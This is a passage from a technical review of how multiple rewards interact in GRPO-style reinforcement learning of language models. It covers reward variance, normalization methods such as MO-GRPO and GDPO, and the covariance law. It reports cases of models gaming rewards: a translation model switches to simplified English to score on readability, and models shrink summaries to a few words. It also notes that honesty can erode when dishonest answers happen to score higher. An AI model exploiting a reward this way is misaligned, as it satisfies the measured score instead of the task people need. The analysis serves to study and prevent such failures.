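| Hard plus 256 easy | 8.22% | 23.81% | 57.19% |
| Hard plus about 1,000 easy | 2.24% | 25.12% | 61.88% |

Adding easy problems cut single-attempt success on the hard ones by as much as five-sixths. Dilution may explain some of this, because only a fifth of the problems in the largest mixture were hard, so a run of a given length would spend fewer attempts on them. But progress on the hard problems also levelled off in the equal mixture while it continued in the hard-only run, and dilution alone would slow progress without reducing the level it eventually reaches.

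Qu and colleagues added copies of the hard problems that included the start of a written solution, so that the model sometimes succeeded. With about 1,000 easy problems still in the mixture, single-attempt success on the original hard problems then rose from 2.24% to 13.98%, slightly above the hard-only run. This improvement is the strongest sign that the obstacle was too few successes on the hard problems.

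They also trained the model on just one easy and one hard problem. An unrelated easy problem slowed learning on the hard one considerably, while a closely related easy problem of the same difficulty slowed it less. This fits the interference condition, though a single hard problem is weak evidence.

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, measured interference on problems outside the current training batch. They collected correct solutions from the starting model and found that these became steadily less probable as GRPO training went on. Performance tended to worsen on problems that the starting model had rarely solved. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a science and maths test called Minerva, single-attempt accuracy rose from 11.60% to 29.40%, but the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell from 66.91% to 60.66%.

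When they trained only on problems where the model's most probable answer was wrong, these figures became 30.42% and 71.70%. This suggests that the easy problems had done harm, but the new method also changed the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the selection of problems. The decline also didn't appear on every test, since GRPO improved the same model's success over many attempts on the 2024 AIME.

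Easy problems can also help a model learn hard ones. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses tasks of increasing length and finds that when difficulty rises gradually, progress on one level raises the success rate on the next above chance. A large jump in difficulty produces a long plateau followed by a sudden improvement. The effect of an easy task therefore depends on whether it teaches something that the hard task needs.

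These reinforcement learning results all concern easy and hard problems under a single reward for correctness. The experiments did not test separate rewards, such as one for accuracy and one for honesty, though these could meet the same two conditions.

### When a delay becomes lasting

In Schaul and colleagues' equations, the lagging component always recovers eventually, because any success rate above zero produces some gradient and success in both situations is the only stable end point. But the equations assume unlimited samples, while a real run draws a handful of responses per prompt. If interference pushes a success rate down to 0.01%, fewer than one in a thousand groups of eight responses contains a success to learn from.

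Interference and coupling therefore turn a delay into lasting suppression when they push a success rate so low that the model stops producing successes for the rest of the run. A rare success can still start a recovery if there is no interference, as it did in Qu and colleagues' hard-only run, which began with the model solving almost none of the problems. Without coupling, the neglected objective keeps a strong gradient that can counteract the interference. When features share a loss, however, a fast one can block a slow one without reinforcement learning or conflicting gradients, by leaving almost no loss to reduce.

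If an objective stalls in joint training but does better when trained separately, the developer can check whether the joint run still produces any successes on it. If it does, the objective may recover once the faster ones saturate. If it doesn't, more steps of the same training probably won't help much, and the developer has to supply successes from elsewhere, as Qu and colleagues did with partial solutions.

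## How reward variance divides influence in reinforcement learning

GRPO normally computes the advantage from the sum of a response's rewards, so each reward can affect the update only through the differences it creates between responses to the same prompt. If one reward varies widely among those responses and another barely varies, the first largely determines which responses the update reinforces, even when both have the same weight.

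### A reward's correlation with the advantage

In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) measured a reward's influence by its correlation with the advantage. The update reinforces the responses that score high on a reward when this correlation is near 1, but the reward barely affects which responses are reinforced when it is near 0.

Suppose there are $K$ rewards, $R_1$ to $R_K$, and their sum has standard deviation $\sigma$. The advantage $A$ is the sum minus its mean, divided by $\sigma$. Subtracting a constant doesn't affect a covariance, so the covariance between one reward and the advantage is

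$$\mathrm{Cov}(R_i, A) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R_i,\ R_1 + \dots + R_K)}{\sigma} = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + X_i}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the reward's own variance and $X_i$ is the sum of its covariances with the other rewards. To get the correlation, divide by the standard deviations of $R_i$ and $A$. The second of these is 1, because the advantage is already normalized:

$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + X_i}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}$$

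If the rewards are uncorrelated, $X_i$ is zero and the formula reduces to $\sigma_i/\sigma$. For example, if one of two uncorrelated rewards has five times the standard deviation of the other, their correlations with the total reward are 0.98 and 0.20. Multiplying a reward by a weight multiplies its standard deviation by the same factor, so rewards with equal weights but different standard deviations have unequal influence.

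A reward has more influence when it tends to agree with the others. If its negative covariances with them outweigh its own variance, its correlation with the combined reward becomes negative and the update favours responses that score worse on it, which is one way performance on an objective can decline.

Ichihara and colleagues show that the same correlations hold for Dr. GRPO, the variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Dividing every advantage in a group by the same number cannot change a correlation, so the imbalance comes from adding the rewards.

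A reward with a larger variance isn't necessarily more informative. In one experiment, a small network chose among 50 actions, each scored by three rewards. Nearly the same actions had the highest average scores under all three rewards, but the rewards' random noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. The middle reward also had a tenth of the noisiest one subtracted from it. GRPO and Dr. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, because the noisiest reward dominated the advantage.

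### Readability against accuracy in translation

The effect was larger when Ichihara and colleagues trained three language models of about 3 billion parameters to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward, BLEURT, scored how closely the translation matched a reference. The other, jReadability, scored how easy the Japanese was to read. On the test sentences, the standard deviation of the untrained models' jReadability scores was 2.2 to 3.4 times that of their BLEURT scores, depending on the model and type of text. The jReadability scores also varied more than the BLEURT scores during GRPO training.

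The table gives results for two of the models. In the last column, GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model's translations with those of the untrained model.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred to untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina, untrained | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50.0% |
| Sarashina, rewards summed | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina, normalized separately | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
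| Llama, untrained | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| Llama, rewards summed | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama, normalized separately | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

When trained on the summed rewards, Llama eventually stopped writing Japanese. It answered one request with a simplified English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability because it contained no difficult Japanese words. The accuracy reward penalized such answers, but its small spread gave it too little influence to prevent them.

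Sarashina reached an accuracy score of 0.70 when trained on accuracy alone, 0.62 when trained on the summed rewards, and 0.69 when each reward was normalized separately. Readability had therefore crowded out accuracy, and normalizing the rewards separately recovered nearly all of the loss.

The readability measure itself caused part of the problem. In a similar English–Chinese experiment, training with GRPO raised Llama's share of non-Chinese outputs from 14.7% to 68.7%. When Ichihara and colleagues changed the readability reward to penalize text in the wrong language, that share fell to 1.2%. GRPO's translations then won 71.5% of comparisons with the untrained model, close to the 74.0% won with separate normalization. Changing the reward removed most of the harm without changing the algorithm.

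Another test rescaled the rewards with fixed means and standard deviations estimated from older translation data. This also prevented the collapse, which suggests that a sensible relative scale matters more than recalculating it for every group. The problem doesn't arise in every model. Ordinary GRPO made the output of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 more readable without reducing its accuracy.

### One reward met half the time and one met rarely

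MO-GRPO, the method that Ichihara and colleagues propose, normalizes each reward within the group before adding:

$$A^{\mathrm{MO}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_i)}{\mathrm{std}(R_i)}$$

This is equivalent to weighting each reward by one over its standard deviation. If the $K$ rewards are uncorrelated, each then has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage, whatever its original standard deviation.

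A pass-or-fail reward with success rate $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$. An easy reward that 50% of responses earn therefore has variance 0.25, and a hard one that 2% earn has variance 0.0196. If the two are uncorrelated, their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.2696}$, or about 0.52.

| Reward | Success rate | Standard deviation | Correlation when summed | Correlation when normalized separately |
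|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Hard | 2% | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.71 |

These correlations assume a very large group. In a group of eight, the probability that no response earns the hard reward is $0.98^8$, or 85%. When that happens, the hard reward is the same for every response, so it contributes nothing under either method. For at least half of the groups to contain a success, each would need 35 responses.

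Separate normalization helps when a success does appear. Suppose one response in a group of eight earns only the hard reward, four earn only the easy one, and three earn neither.

| Response | Total reward | Advantage when summed | Advantage when normalized separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard reward only | 1 | 0.77 | 1.65 |
| Easy reward only | 1 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Neither | 0 | −1.29 | −1.38 |

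GRPO gives the rare success the same advantage as each of four ordinary responses. With separate normalization, its advantage is more than twice theirs. Over many prompts, this could substantially speed up learning on the hard reward, but the model still has to produce the successes.

### When the gradient vanishes

A reward loses influence well before its variance reaches zero. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a limit on the length of the expected-reward gradient for a single prompt:

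$$\text{gradient length} \le 6\,L\,\gamma\;\sigma_r^{2/3}$$

Here $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's possible responses, $L$ is the response length, and $\gamma$ measures how much the model's token scores change when its parameters change. If the standard deviation falls by a factor of 1,000, the limit falls by a factor of 100. The average reward doesn't appear in the formula, so a prompt can have almost no gradient even when every response to it is bad.

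As with objectives of unequal gradient size, Adam doesn't solve this problem, because it rescales the combined gradient of the whole batch.

To separate this effect from the difficulty of finding a good response by chance, Razin and colleagues used classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could calculate the exact gradient instead of sampling. They first trained networks to divide their predictions among several labels for each example. For some examples, they then changed the correct label to one the network rarely chose. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised learning did so quickly.

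Let $\sigma_r$ be the standard deviation of the reward. In a simplified linear model, training time provably grows at least in proportion to $1/\sigma_r^2$ for reinforcement learning, and at most in proportion to the logarithm of $1/\sigma_r$ for supervised learning. Dividing $\sigma_r$ by ten multiplies the lower limit for reinforcement learning by 100 but adds only a constant to the upper limit for supervised learning.

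They found many low-variance prompts with poor rewards in three of the seven text-generation datasets they examined. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, reinforcement learning alone reached a test reward of 0.116, compared with 0.544 when a supervised phase came first. Raising the learning rate, sampling more varied responses or rewarding randomness did not improve the training reward. With a shorter supervised phase, which used 1% of the examples and 40% of the usual steps, reinforcement learning still reached 96% of the reward it achieved after a full one. The supervised phase raised the variance on many prompts, which gave reinforcement learning differences in reward to learn from. Qu and colleagues' partial solutions to hard maths problems worked in a similar way.

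These experiments used PPO, an older algorithm, on small models with one reward at a time. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation partly counteracts the vanishing gradient but also increases the noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum squared error of GRPO's gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the reward variance, other things being equal. *TRiMS* (2026) attributes unstable training to groups with a single success and divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead. This makes updates steadier, but it gives less weight to the rare successes that a hard objective depends on.

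### How different scores become the same advantage

Adding rewards together hides which ones a response earned, and normalizing the total discards more information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, illustrates this with two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards. If the total rewards are 0 and 1, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. It gives the same advantages if the totals are 0 and 2, because dividing by the standard deviation rescales any gap between two responses to the same size. A response that earns both rewards therefore gets no more credit than one that earns only one.

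Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove in *BalCapRL*, a paper from Apple, that adding rewards together also loses information when the rewards are continuous. If the other responses in the group stay the same, a response's advantage under GRPO depends only on its total reward.

GDPO first normalizes each reward within the group, as MO-GRPO does. Totals of 0 and 2 then give advantages of −1.41 and 1.41, twice the size of those for totals of 0 and 1. GDPO also normalizes the summed advantages across the whole batch of prompts:

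$$\hat A = \frac{A - \mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}(A)}$$

The summed advantages already average zero, so this step in effect divides them all by the same number. It keeps them from growing as developers add rewards and leaves their relative sizes unchanged. Liu and colleagues report that training without this step occasionally failed to converge.

GDPO doesn't preserve every difference. Liu and colleagues describe a group of three responses where the first two earn one reward and the third earns the other. With equal weights, the two sets of normalized scores are exact opposites, so the advantages are zero, as they are under GRPO, although Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would make them non-zero. *GD²PO* (2026) notes more generally that opposing advantages can cancel when GDPO adds them.

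In a tool-use experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Over five runs, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation reached 29.3% accuracy but never produced the correct format.

The different reward ranges may explain that failure. When the responses in a group tie on correctness, their rewards differ only in format, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation scales this small difference up to about the size of a difference in correctness. Without the division, groups that differ in correctness produce much larger advantages and can outweigh groups that differ only in format.

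### Length against correctness

Liu and colleagues next trained reasoning models on competition maths. One reward was 1 for a correct answer, and the other was 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 of the 500 training steps, under both GRPO and GDPO. Correctness dipped during the same period. It later recovered more under GDPO than under GRPO, where it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

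They then tried to protect correctness in a 7-billion-parameter model by lowering the weight on length. Before training, this model solved 55.4% of the AIME 2024 problems, and 85.6% of its responses were too long.

| Length reward | GDPO accuracy | GDPO over-length | GRPO accuracy | GRPO over-length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 53.1% | 0.2% | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Weight 0.75 | 54.4% | 1.5% | 51.2% | 2.5% |
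| Weight 0.5 | 53.8% | 0.8% | 52.1% | 2.3% |
| Weight 0.25 | 54.7% | 3.9% | 53.3% | 4.9% |
| Weight 1, paid only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% | 53.3% | 29.2% |

Cutting the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difference in difficulty between the two objectives.

A more specific reason may be that GRPO divides differences in total reward by their standard deviation. If all the responses to a prompt are wrong, only the length reward varies between them. Halving its weight halves both the differences and the standard deviation, so the advantages don't change. The length reward therefore has its full effect on the hardest problems at any positive weight. In GDPO, lowering the weight does reduce the length advantages in groups of wrong responses, but they still favour shorter responses, and there is no correctness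 advantage to offset them.

### Paying for length only when the answer is correct

The last row of the table shows the effect of a conditioned reward, which is given for an easy objective only when the response also meets a harder one. Here, a response received the length reward only if its answer was correct.

| Response | Total with the plain length reward | Total with the conditioned length reward |
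|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct but too long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong but short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and too long | 0 | 0 |

A short wrong answer no longer receives as much reward as a long correct one. If every answer in a group is wrong, every total reward is zero, so that group does not train the model to be brief.

Conditioning the length reward on correctness also shifts influence towards correctness. Suppose half the responses are correct and 90% are short enough, independently of each other. If the two rewards are normalized separately without conditioning, correctness and brevity each have a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage. With conditioning, the correlation is 0.98 for correctness and 0.15 for brevity, because the length reward then depends mainly on whether the answer is correct.

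This helps explain why GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, while over-length responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. On the easier MATH problems, where most answers were correct, over-length responses rose only to 1.4%.

Average accuracy over five maths tests rose from 68.8% to 70.4%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gain of 4.6 points there amounts to between one and two more problems solved, and the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. For GRPO, conditioning at full weight left the five-test average at 68.3%. When Liu and colleagues also cut the length weight to 0.25, the average reached 70.6%, but 20.2% of responses were too long. Lowering the length reward's weight had a much clearer effect on length under both methods once the reward was conditioned.

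### Where separate normalization fails

Separate normalization can give too much weight to a reward that is nearly saturated. A reward that 98% of responses earn has the same variance as one that 2% earn, so normalization enlarges both by the same factor, even though the model has almost nothing left to gain on the first. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* gives this as its reason for discounting rewards close to their maximum.

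The problem is easy to see in a group of eight responses where four are correct and one of those four is the only response that exceeds the length limit.

| Response | Number | Advantage when summed | Advantage when normalized separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, within the limit | 3 | 1.29 | 1.38 |
| Correct, too long | 1 | −0.77 | −1.65 |
| Wrong, within the limit | 4 | −0.77 | −0.62 |

When each reward is normalized separately, the update discourages the long correct answer more than twice as strongly as the wrong ones. The penalty grows with group size. According to a formula in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026), if only one of 16 responses fails a reward, its advantage on that reward is −3.75, while each of the others has an advantage of 0.25.

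In *DVAO*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the methods under similar conditions. They trained two Qwen3 base models on maths accuracy and a length limit that the models already met in over 90% of their responses. The figures below are averages over five maths tests.

| Training | 4B accuracy | 4B within limit | 8B accuracy | 8B within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 90.4% | 33.3% | 94.3% |
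| Accuracy only | 39.9% | 77.8% | 52.6% | 63.5% |
| Both rewards, summed | 39.0% | 96.4% | 46.3% | 98.7% |
| Both, normalized separately | 38.8% | 96.2% | 45.4% | 98.8% |
| Both, GDPO | 13.4% | 97.8% | 14.7% | 100.0% |

In the 8-billion-parameter model, adding the length reward lowered accuracy by about 6 points compared with training on accuracy alone. Some of this may be a real trade-off, because the accuracy-only model exceeded the length limit in more than a third of its responses. Normalizing the rewards separately didn't reduce the drop in accuracy.

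GDPO did far worse, ending well below the untrained models on accuracy. As Jiang and colleagues describe the methods, GDPO differs from the method in the row above only in normalizing across the batch, so the enlarged penalty for rare failures, which both methods share, cannot explain the collapse by itself. Normalizing across the batch may have made it worse. As more groups tie on both rewards, the standard deviation of the batch shrinks, and dividing by it enlarges the few remaining differences. But Liu and colleagues found that the same step made training more stable, so the cause could also lie in the settings of these runs.

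GDPO also outperformed GRPO in another test of length and correctness. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* reports average maths accuracy of 42.6% for GDPO and 33.2% for GRPO in several training runs of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The model scored 47.8% before this training, but its answers were much longer. Some methods that change the reward weights during training did better than both GDPO and GRPO.

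The strongest independent support comes from Ye and colleagues, who trained a 3-billion-parameter model to describe images. Its three rewards measured whether the statements were correct, how much of a reference description they covered and how well the text read. On DCScore, a measure of correctness and completeness, the model scored 43.3 before this training, 38.0 after training with summed rewards and 52.0 after training with GDPO-style normalization. The model trained with summed rewards also scored below the original model on the other two tests. None of the three rewards was a pass-or-fail check that nearly every response already passed.

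In other settings, the choice between GDPO and GRPO makes little difference. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained four coding models on seven rewards, including valid syntax, successful execution and passing every test. GDPO's average score was within 0.2 points of GRPO's for the three smaller models and 1.6 points higher for the largest.

Overlapping rewards create another imbalance. If two rewards always agree and a third is unrelated to them, then under separate normalization the matching rewards each have a correlation of 0.89 with the advantage, while the third has 0.45. Splitting an easy objective into several checks can therefore increase its influence without any change to their weights. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects more broadly that GDPO still weights rewards implicitly, so conflicting preferences can interfere as before.

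Equal influence can also mean that neither objective improves much. Ichihara and colleagues trained a Qwen model to follow instructions, using a learned quality reward that tends to favour long answers and a second reward for staying close to a reference length. GRPO raised the quality score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered the length score from 0.42 to 0.36. With MO-GRPO, the scores ended at 5.51 and 0.44, close to where they started. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when two rewards conflict and both matter, but the training would not have helped a developer who mainly wanted better answers.

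## Why an objective can decline when gradients do not conflict

An objective can get worse even when every reward has enough influence on the update. If the responses that earn one reward tend to do badly on the others, training on the total reward makes those responses rarer. Lu and Jiang use the term "cross-objective interference" for the broader pattern in which some objectives improve while others decline. They derived a law for whether each objective improves or declines, then compared nine ways of weighting objectives. The law explains only some of the declines they found.

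### The covariance law

Take a single prompt, and let $p(y)$ be the probability that the model gives response $y$, whose combined score is $s(y)$. An idealized training step replaces $p$ with the distribution $q$ that solves

$$\max_q\ \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_q[s] - \tfrac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \Big\}$$

The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty for moving away from the old probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and a larger step size $\eta$ weakens it. The solution multiplies each response's probability by an exponential of its score, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1:

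$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{\eta s(y)}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')\,e^{\eta s(y')}}$$

For a small step, $e^{\eta s}$ is close to $1 + \eta s$ and the denominator is close to $1 + \eta \bar s$, where $\bar s$ is the average score. This gives

$$q(y) \approx p(y)\,\big[1 + \eta\,(s(y) - \bar s)\big]$$

Responses that score above average become more probable, and the rest become less probable. Multiplying both sides by objective $m$'s reward $r_m(y)$, summing over responses and subtracting the old average leaves the change in that objective:

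$$\Delta \bar r_m \approx \eta \sum_y p(y)\, r_m(y)\,(s(y) - \bar s) = \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s)$$

Over many prompts, the change is $\eta$ times the average of these covariances. For a small step, an objective therefore rises if its reward covaries positively with the combined score and falls if it covaries negatively.

Biologists use the same relation, known as the Price equation, to describe natural selection. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) describes it as linking the change in a trait's average to the trait's covariance with fitness. In training, the score takes the place of fitness. The trait needs no weight in the score, so the equation also covers traits that no grader measures. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses it to track these untargeted traits. For example, if honest answers happened to score lower than dishonest ones, honesty would fall even though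 no reward measured it.

### One hard reward against two easy ones

Suppose that three equally weighted pass-or-fail rewards apply to a prompt, and that the model's responses are of three types.

| Response earns | Share of responses | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| The hard reward only | 10% | 1 |
| Both easy rewards | 50% | 2 |
| Nothing | 40% | 0 |

The hard reward's own variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. No response earns it together with an easy reward, so its covariance with each easy one is 0 − 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.05. Its covariance with the total is then

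$$0.09 - 0.05 - 0.05 = -0.01$$

The average total is 1.1, so a response earning the hard reward scores below average. One idealized step with $\eta = 0.1$ lowers the hard reward's success rate from 10% to 9.86%. After 30 such steps, that rate is about 1%, and 99% of responses earn both easy rewards.

If the hard reward has weight $w$, the covariance becomes $0.09w - 0.10$, which is positive when $w$ is above 1.11. Normalizing each reward separately would make the covariance positive here, because dividing by the standard deviations gives the hard reward a relative weight of 1.67. GRPO's own normalization would not help because, as Hu and colleagues point out, it does not change the relative weights.

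A fixed weight slightly above the threshold only postpones the decline. As the easy pair becomes more common, the average score rises, and the weight the hard reward needs to stay above that average approaches 2. With a weight of 1.5, the hard reward's success rate climbs to about 10.8% in the first few steps, then falls to about 4% by step 30. An objective can therefore improve early in training and decline later without any change in the rewards.

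The number of rewards matters too. If the two easy rewards were a single reward with weight 1, the covariance would be 0.09 − 0.05 = 0.04, and the hard objective would improve.

If two pass-or-fail rewards are weighted equally, neither can have a negative covariance with their sum. A response that earns the first reward has a total of at least 1, and a response that misses it has a total of at most 1. Responses that earn it therefore have an average total at least as high as the others. The reward's covariance with the total is $p(1-p)$ times the gap between those two averages, where $p$ is the reward's success rate, so it is zero or positive.

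### Nine weighting methods

Lu and Jiang tested whether better weighting prevents interference. Five of their methods combine rewards, and the last four in the table combine gradients or losses.

| Method | How it sets the balance |
|---|---|
| Linear | Equal, fixed weights |
| Dynamic | Weights that change during training |
| Lagrangian | One main objective, with extra weight on any other that is below a set minimum |
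| Smooth Tchebycheff | More weight on objectives far below the best score seen so far |
| PAMA | Weights from a minimum-norm calculation on the rewards |
| MGDA | Weights that give the shortest combined gradient |
| GradNorm | Weights that bring gradient lengths towards chosen targets |
| Nash-MTL | Weights from a bargaining formula |
| FAMO | Weights that favour objectives whose losses are falling slowly |

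The six datasets covered competition maths (MATH-500), school maths (GSM8K), instruction following (IFEval), programming (MBPP), safety (PKU-SafeRLHF) and summarization (XSum). Each combined a main task objective with one or two others. Most runs used a policy-gradient method without GRPO's clipping rule.

Lu and Jiang counted an objective's fall from its peak as interference only if it exceeded 15% of the objective's range and met other conditions. They chose 15% because it separated their two kinds of run. Models trained only on accuracy lost at most 11% of the range, while the jointly trained models in the same comparison lost 23% to 45%.

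The paper tested ten methods, including its own, on three small models using MATH-500. By this definition, 19 of the 30 runs showed interference, and accuracy declined in all 19. Eighteen of them were on two versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. On the newer Qwen3-1.7B, most methods improved accuracy, conciseness and clarity together, and only equal weighting produced interference. When the experiment was repeated with GRPO, interference appeared on the same Qwen2.5 models, so clipping was not the cause. One method again produced interference on Qwen3, but it was a different one, which is a reason for caution about results from single runs.

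The comparison with separate training shows when the loss occurred. The table gives averages over three runs of the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Trained on | Accuracy, steps 20–40 | Final accuracy | Final length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.506 | 0.535 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.416 | 0.134 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.003 | 0.000 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.465 | 0.359 | 113 |

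At first, accuracy was only slightly lower in joint training than when it was trained alone. It then fell by 0.141 from its peak as the responses became very short, compared with a fall of 0.059 when it was trained alone. Part of the loss may be a real trade-off, because a small model may need more than 113 tokens to solve a competition problem. The Lagrangian and Tchebycheff methods ended at an accuracy of about 0.44, but their responses were three to four times as long as those of other methods.

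Shorter outputs did similar damage on two other datasets. On the programming problems, Qwen2.5's programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19, and the share that passed all tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424. In summarization, one reward measured how much of a reference summary the model's summary covered. A second measured how much of the model's summary appeared in the reference, so a few well-chosen words could score well on it. Summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and coverage fell from 0.241 to 0.054. Neither dataset had matching single-objective runs, so the evidence for crowding out is weaker than on MATH-500.

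Accuracy also fell on four of the five larger models. It dropped from a peak of 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B, and it ended below its starting value on Llama 3.1 8B (0.50 to 0.38) and Ministral 8B (0.74 to 0.51). On DeepSeek-7B it fell from 0.23 to 0.19. Qwen3-8B again improved, from 0.31 to 0.80 on MATH-500. These runs did not all use the same maths problems or weighting method, but the same contrast between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 appeared at both sizes.

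### Declines without conflicting gradients

Researchers often look for conflict by measuring the cosine similarity between two objectives' gradients, which is negative when the gradients point in opposing directions. Lu and Jiang measured it on three models and found no sign of persistent conflict, since the cosines were mostly zero or positive and moved towards zero during training.

Declines are harder to explain when gradients do not conflict. The inner product of an objective's gradient with the sum of all the gradients is its own squared length plus its inner products with the others. If none of those are negative, a sufficiently small step along the sum cannot make the objective worse. The same limit applies to the covariance law, because in the idealized step the covariance between two rewards plays the same role as the inner product. In the three-reward example, the hard reward has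 a slightly negative covariance with each easy one, and together these outweigh its own variance.

The near-zero cosines may partly be a feature of reinforcement learning. Advantages in a GRPO group sum to zero, so any gradient direction that all the responses share equally cancels out. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) shows that this limits how closely the gradients of different tasks can align. A cosine near zero is therefore weak evidence that two objectives are largely unrelated. That analysis covers separate tasks, however, while Lu and Jiang's rewards all scored the same responses.

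Real training also differs from the small-step calculation in several ways. Each update uses a noisy sample of responses, and Adam rescales the gradient separately for every parameter. An update can also affect test problems differently from training problems. This difference could matter a great deal on MATH-500. Lu and Jiang trained on 300 of its 500 problems, so a run of 315 steps with 32 problems per step went through the training set more than 30 times.

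A model could memorize the answers to those 300 problems and learn to give them briefly. Its short responses would then be correct in training, so accuracy would keep a positive covariance with the total there, but they would often be wrong on new problems. Lu and Jiang report only test results, which cannot confirm or rule out this explanation. Repetition alone cannot explain the whole decline, since the model trained only on accuracy lost much less.

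Gradients that do not conflict can still slow training if their sizes differ. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on helpfulness and harmlessness. Adding the two gradients directly produced no conflicts, and the model scored 5.19 for usefulness and 6.70 for harmlessness. When they partly evened out the gradients' sizes, without treating conflicts, the scores were 5.56 and 6.86. The unequal gradients had slowed improvement on both objectives but had not caused a decline.

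### Where the law fails

Lu and Jiang recorded the covariances during training with equal weights. For several objectives, the table shows the average covariance, the share of prompts on which the covariance was negative, and the change in test score over training.

| Objective | Average covariance | Negative on | Change in test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths: accuracy | 0.0144 | 0% of prompts | +0.77 |
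| Summaries: faithfulness | 0.0030 | 0.1% | +0.64 |
| Programming: pass rate | 0.0081 | 0% | −0.14 |
| Summaries: coverage | 0.0004 | 1.9% | −0.19 |
| Instruction following: word count | 0.0003 | 41.6% | −0.04 |
| Safety: word count | −0.0001 | 28.6% | +0.33 |

The first two rows fit the law well. On school maths, accuracy rose from 0.08 to 0.90 in 35 steps, with an average covariance of 0.057. It then levelled off as the covariance fell to 0.009. The covariance is small on a plateau because a saturated reward has little variance.

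The clearest example is the pass rate on programming problems. Lu and Jiang used two equally weighted pass-or-fail rewards, which made a negative covariance mathematically impossible, yet the pass rate fell. Coverage in the summaries also collapsed, despite a positive average covariance. Competition maths had three pass-or-fail rewards, which made a negative covariance possible. It occurred on fewer than 1% of prompts for every objective, yet accuracy still fell from its peak.

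The law concerns the average covariance over prompts. For the word count on instruction-following prompts, which Lu and Jiang use as a stand-in for helpfulness, that average was slightly positive and should have produced a small rise. Lu and Jiang treat the observed fall as a success for the law because the covariance was negative on so many prompts. The fall was 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across three runs, so this case provides little evidence either way. The safety result is also uncertain, since its average covariance of −0.0001 is almost zero and may have been positive while the word count was rising.

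Lu and Jiang attribute the failures to the law being local, meaning that it covers one small step and not a whole run. Also, when the covariance is positive but close to zero, the objective improves slowly, and noise can reverse the improvement.

### COVER

Lu and Jiang nevertheless used the covariance as a warning signal in their method, COVER. For each objective, COVER keeps a running average of the covariance between the objective's reward and the advantage that the update applies to each response. When this average falls below a chosen target, COVER raises the objective's weight in proportion to the shortfall. With their settings, a shortfall of 0.1 raises the weight by about 0.5% at each step. COVER never lowers a weight, though an objective's share of the total weight can shrink when other weights grow.

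In a single run on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy under COVER fell 0.04 from its peak, compared with 0.14 under equal weights. Averages over three runs were less favourable to COVER. The table shows how the accuracy target affected the results.

| Target | Final share of weight on accuracy | Final accuracy | Drop from peak | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 |
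| 0.05 | 33% | 0.369 | 0.151 | 0.975 |
| 0.10 | 34% | 0.352 | 0.158 | 0.968 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 |
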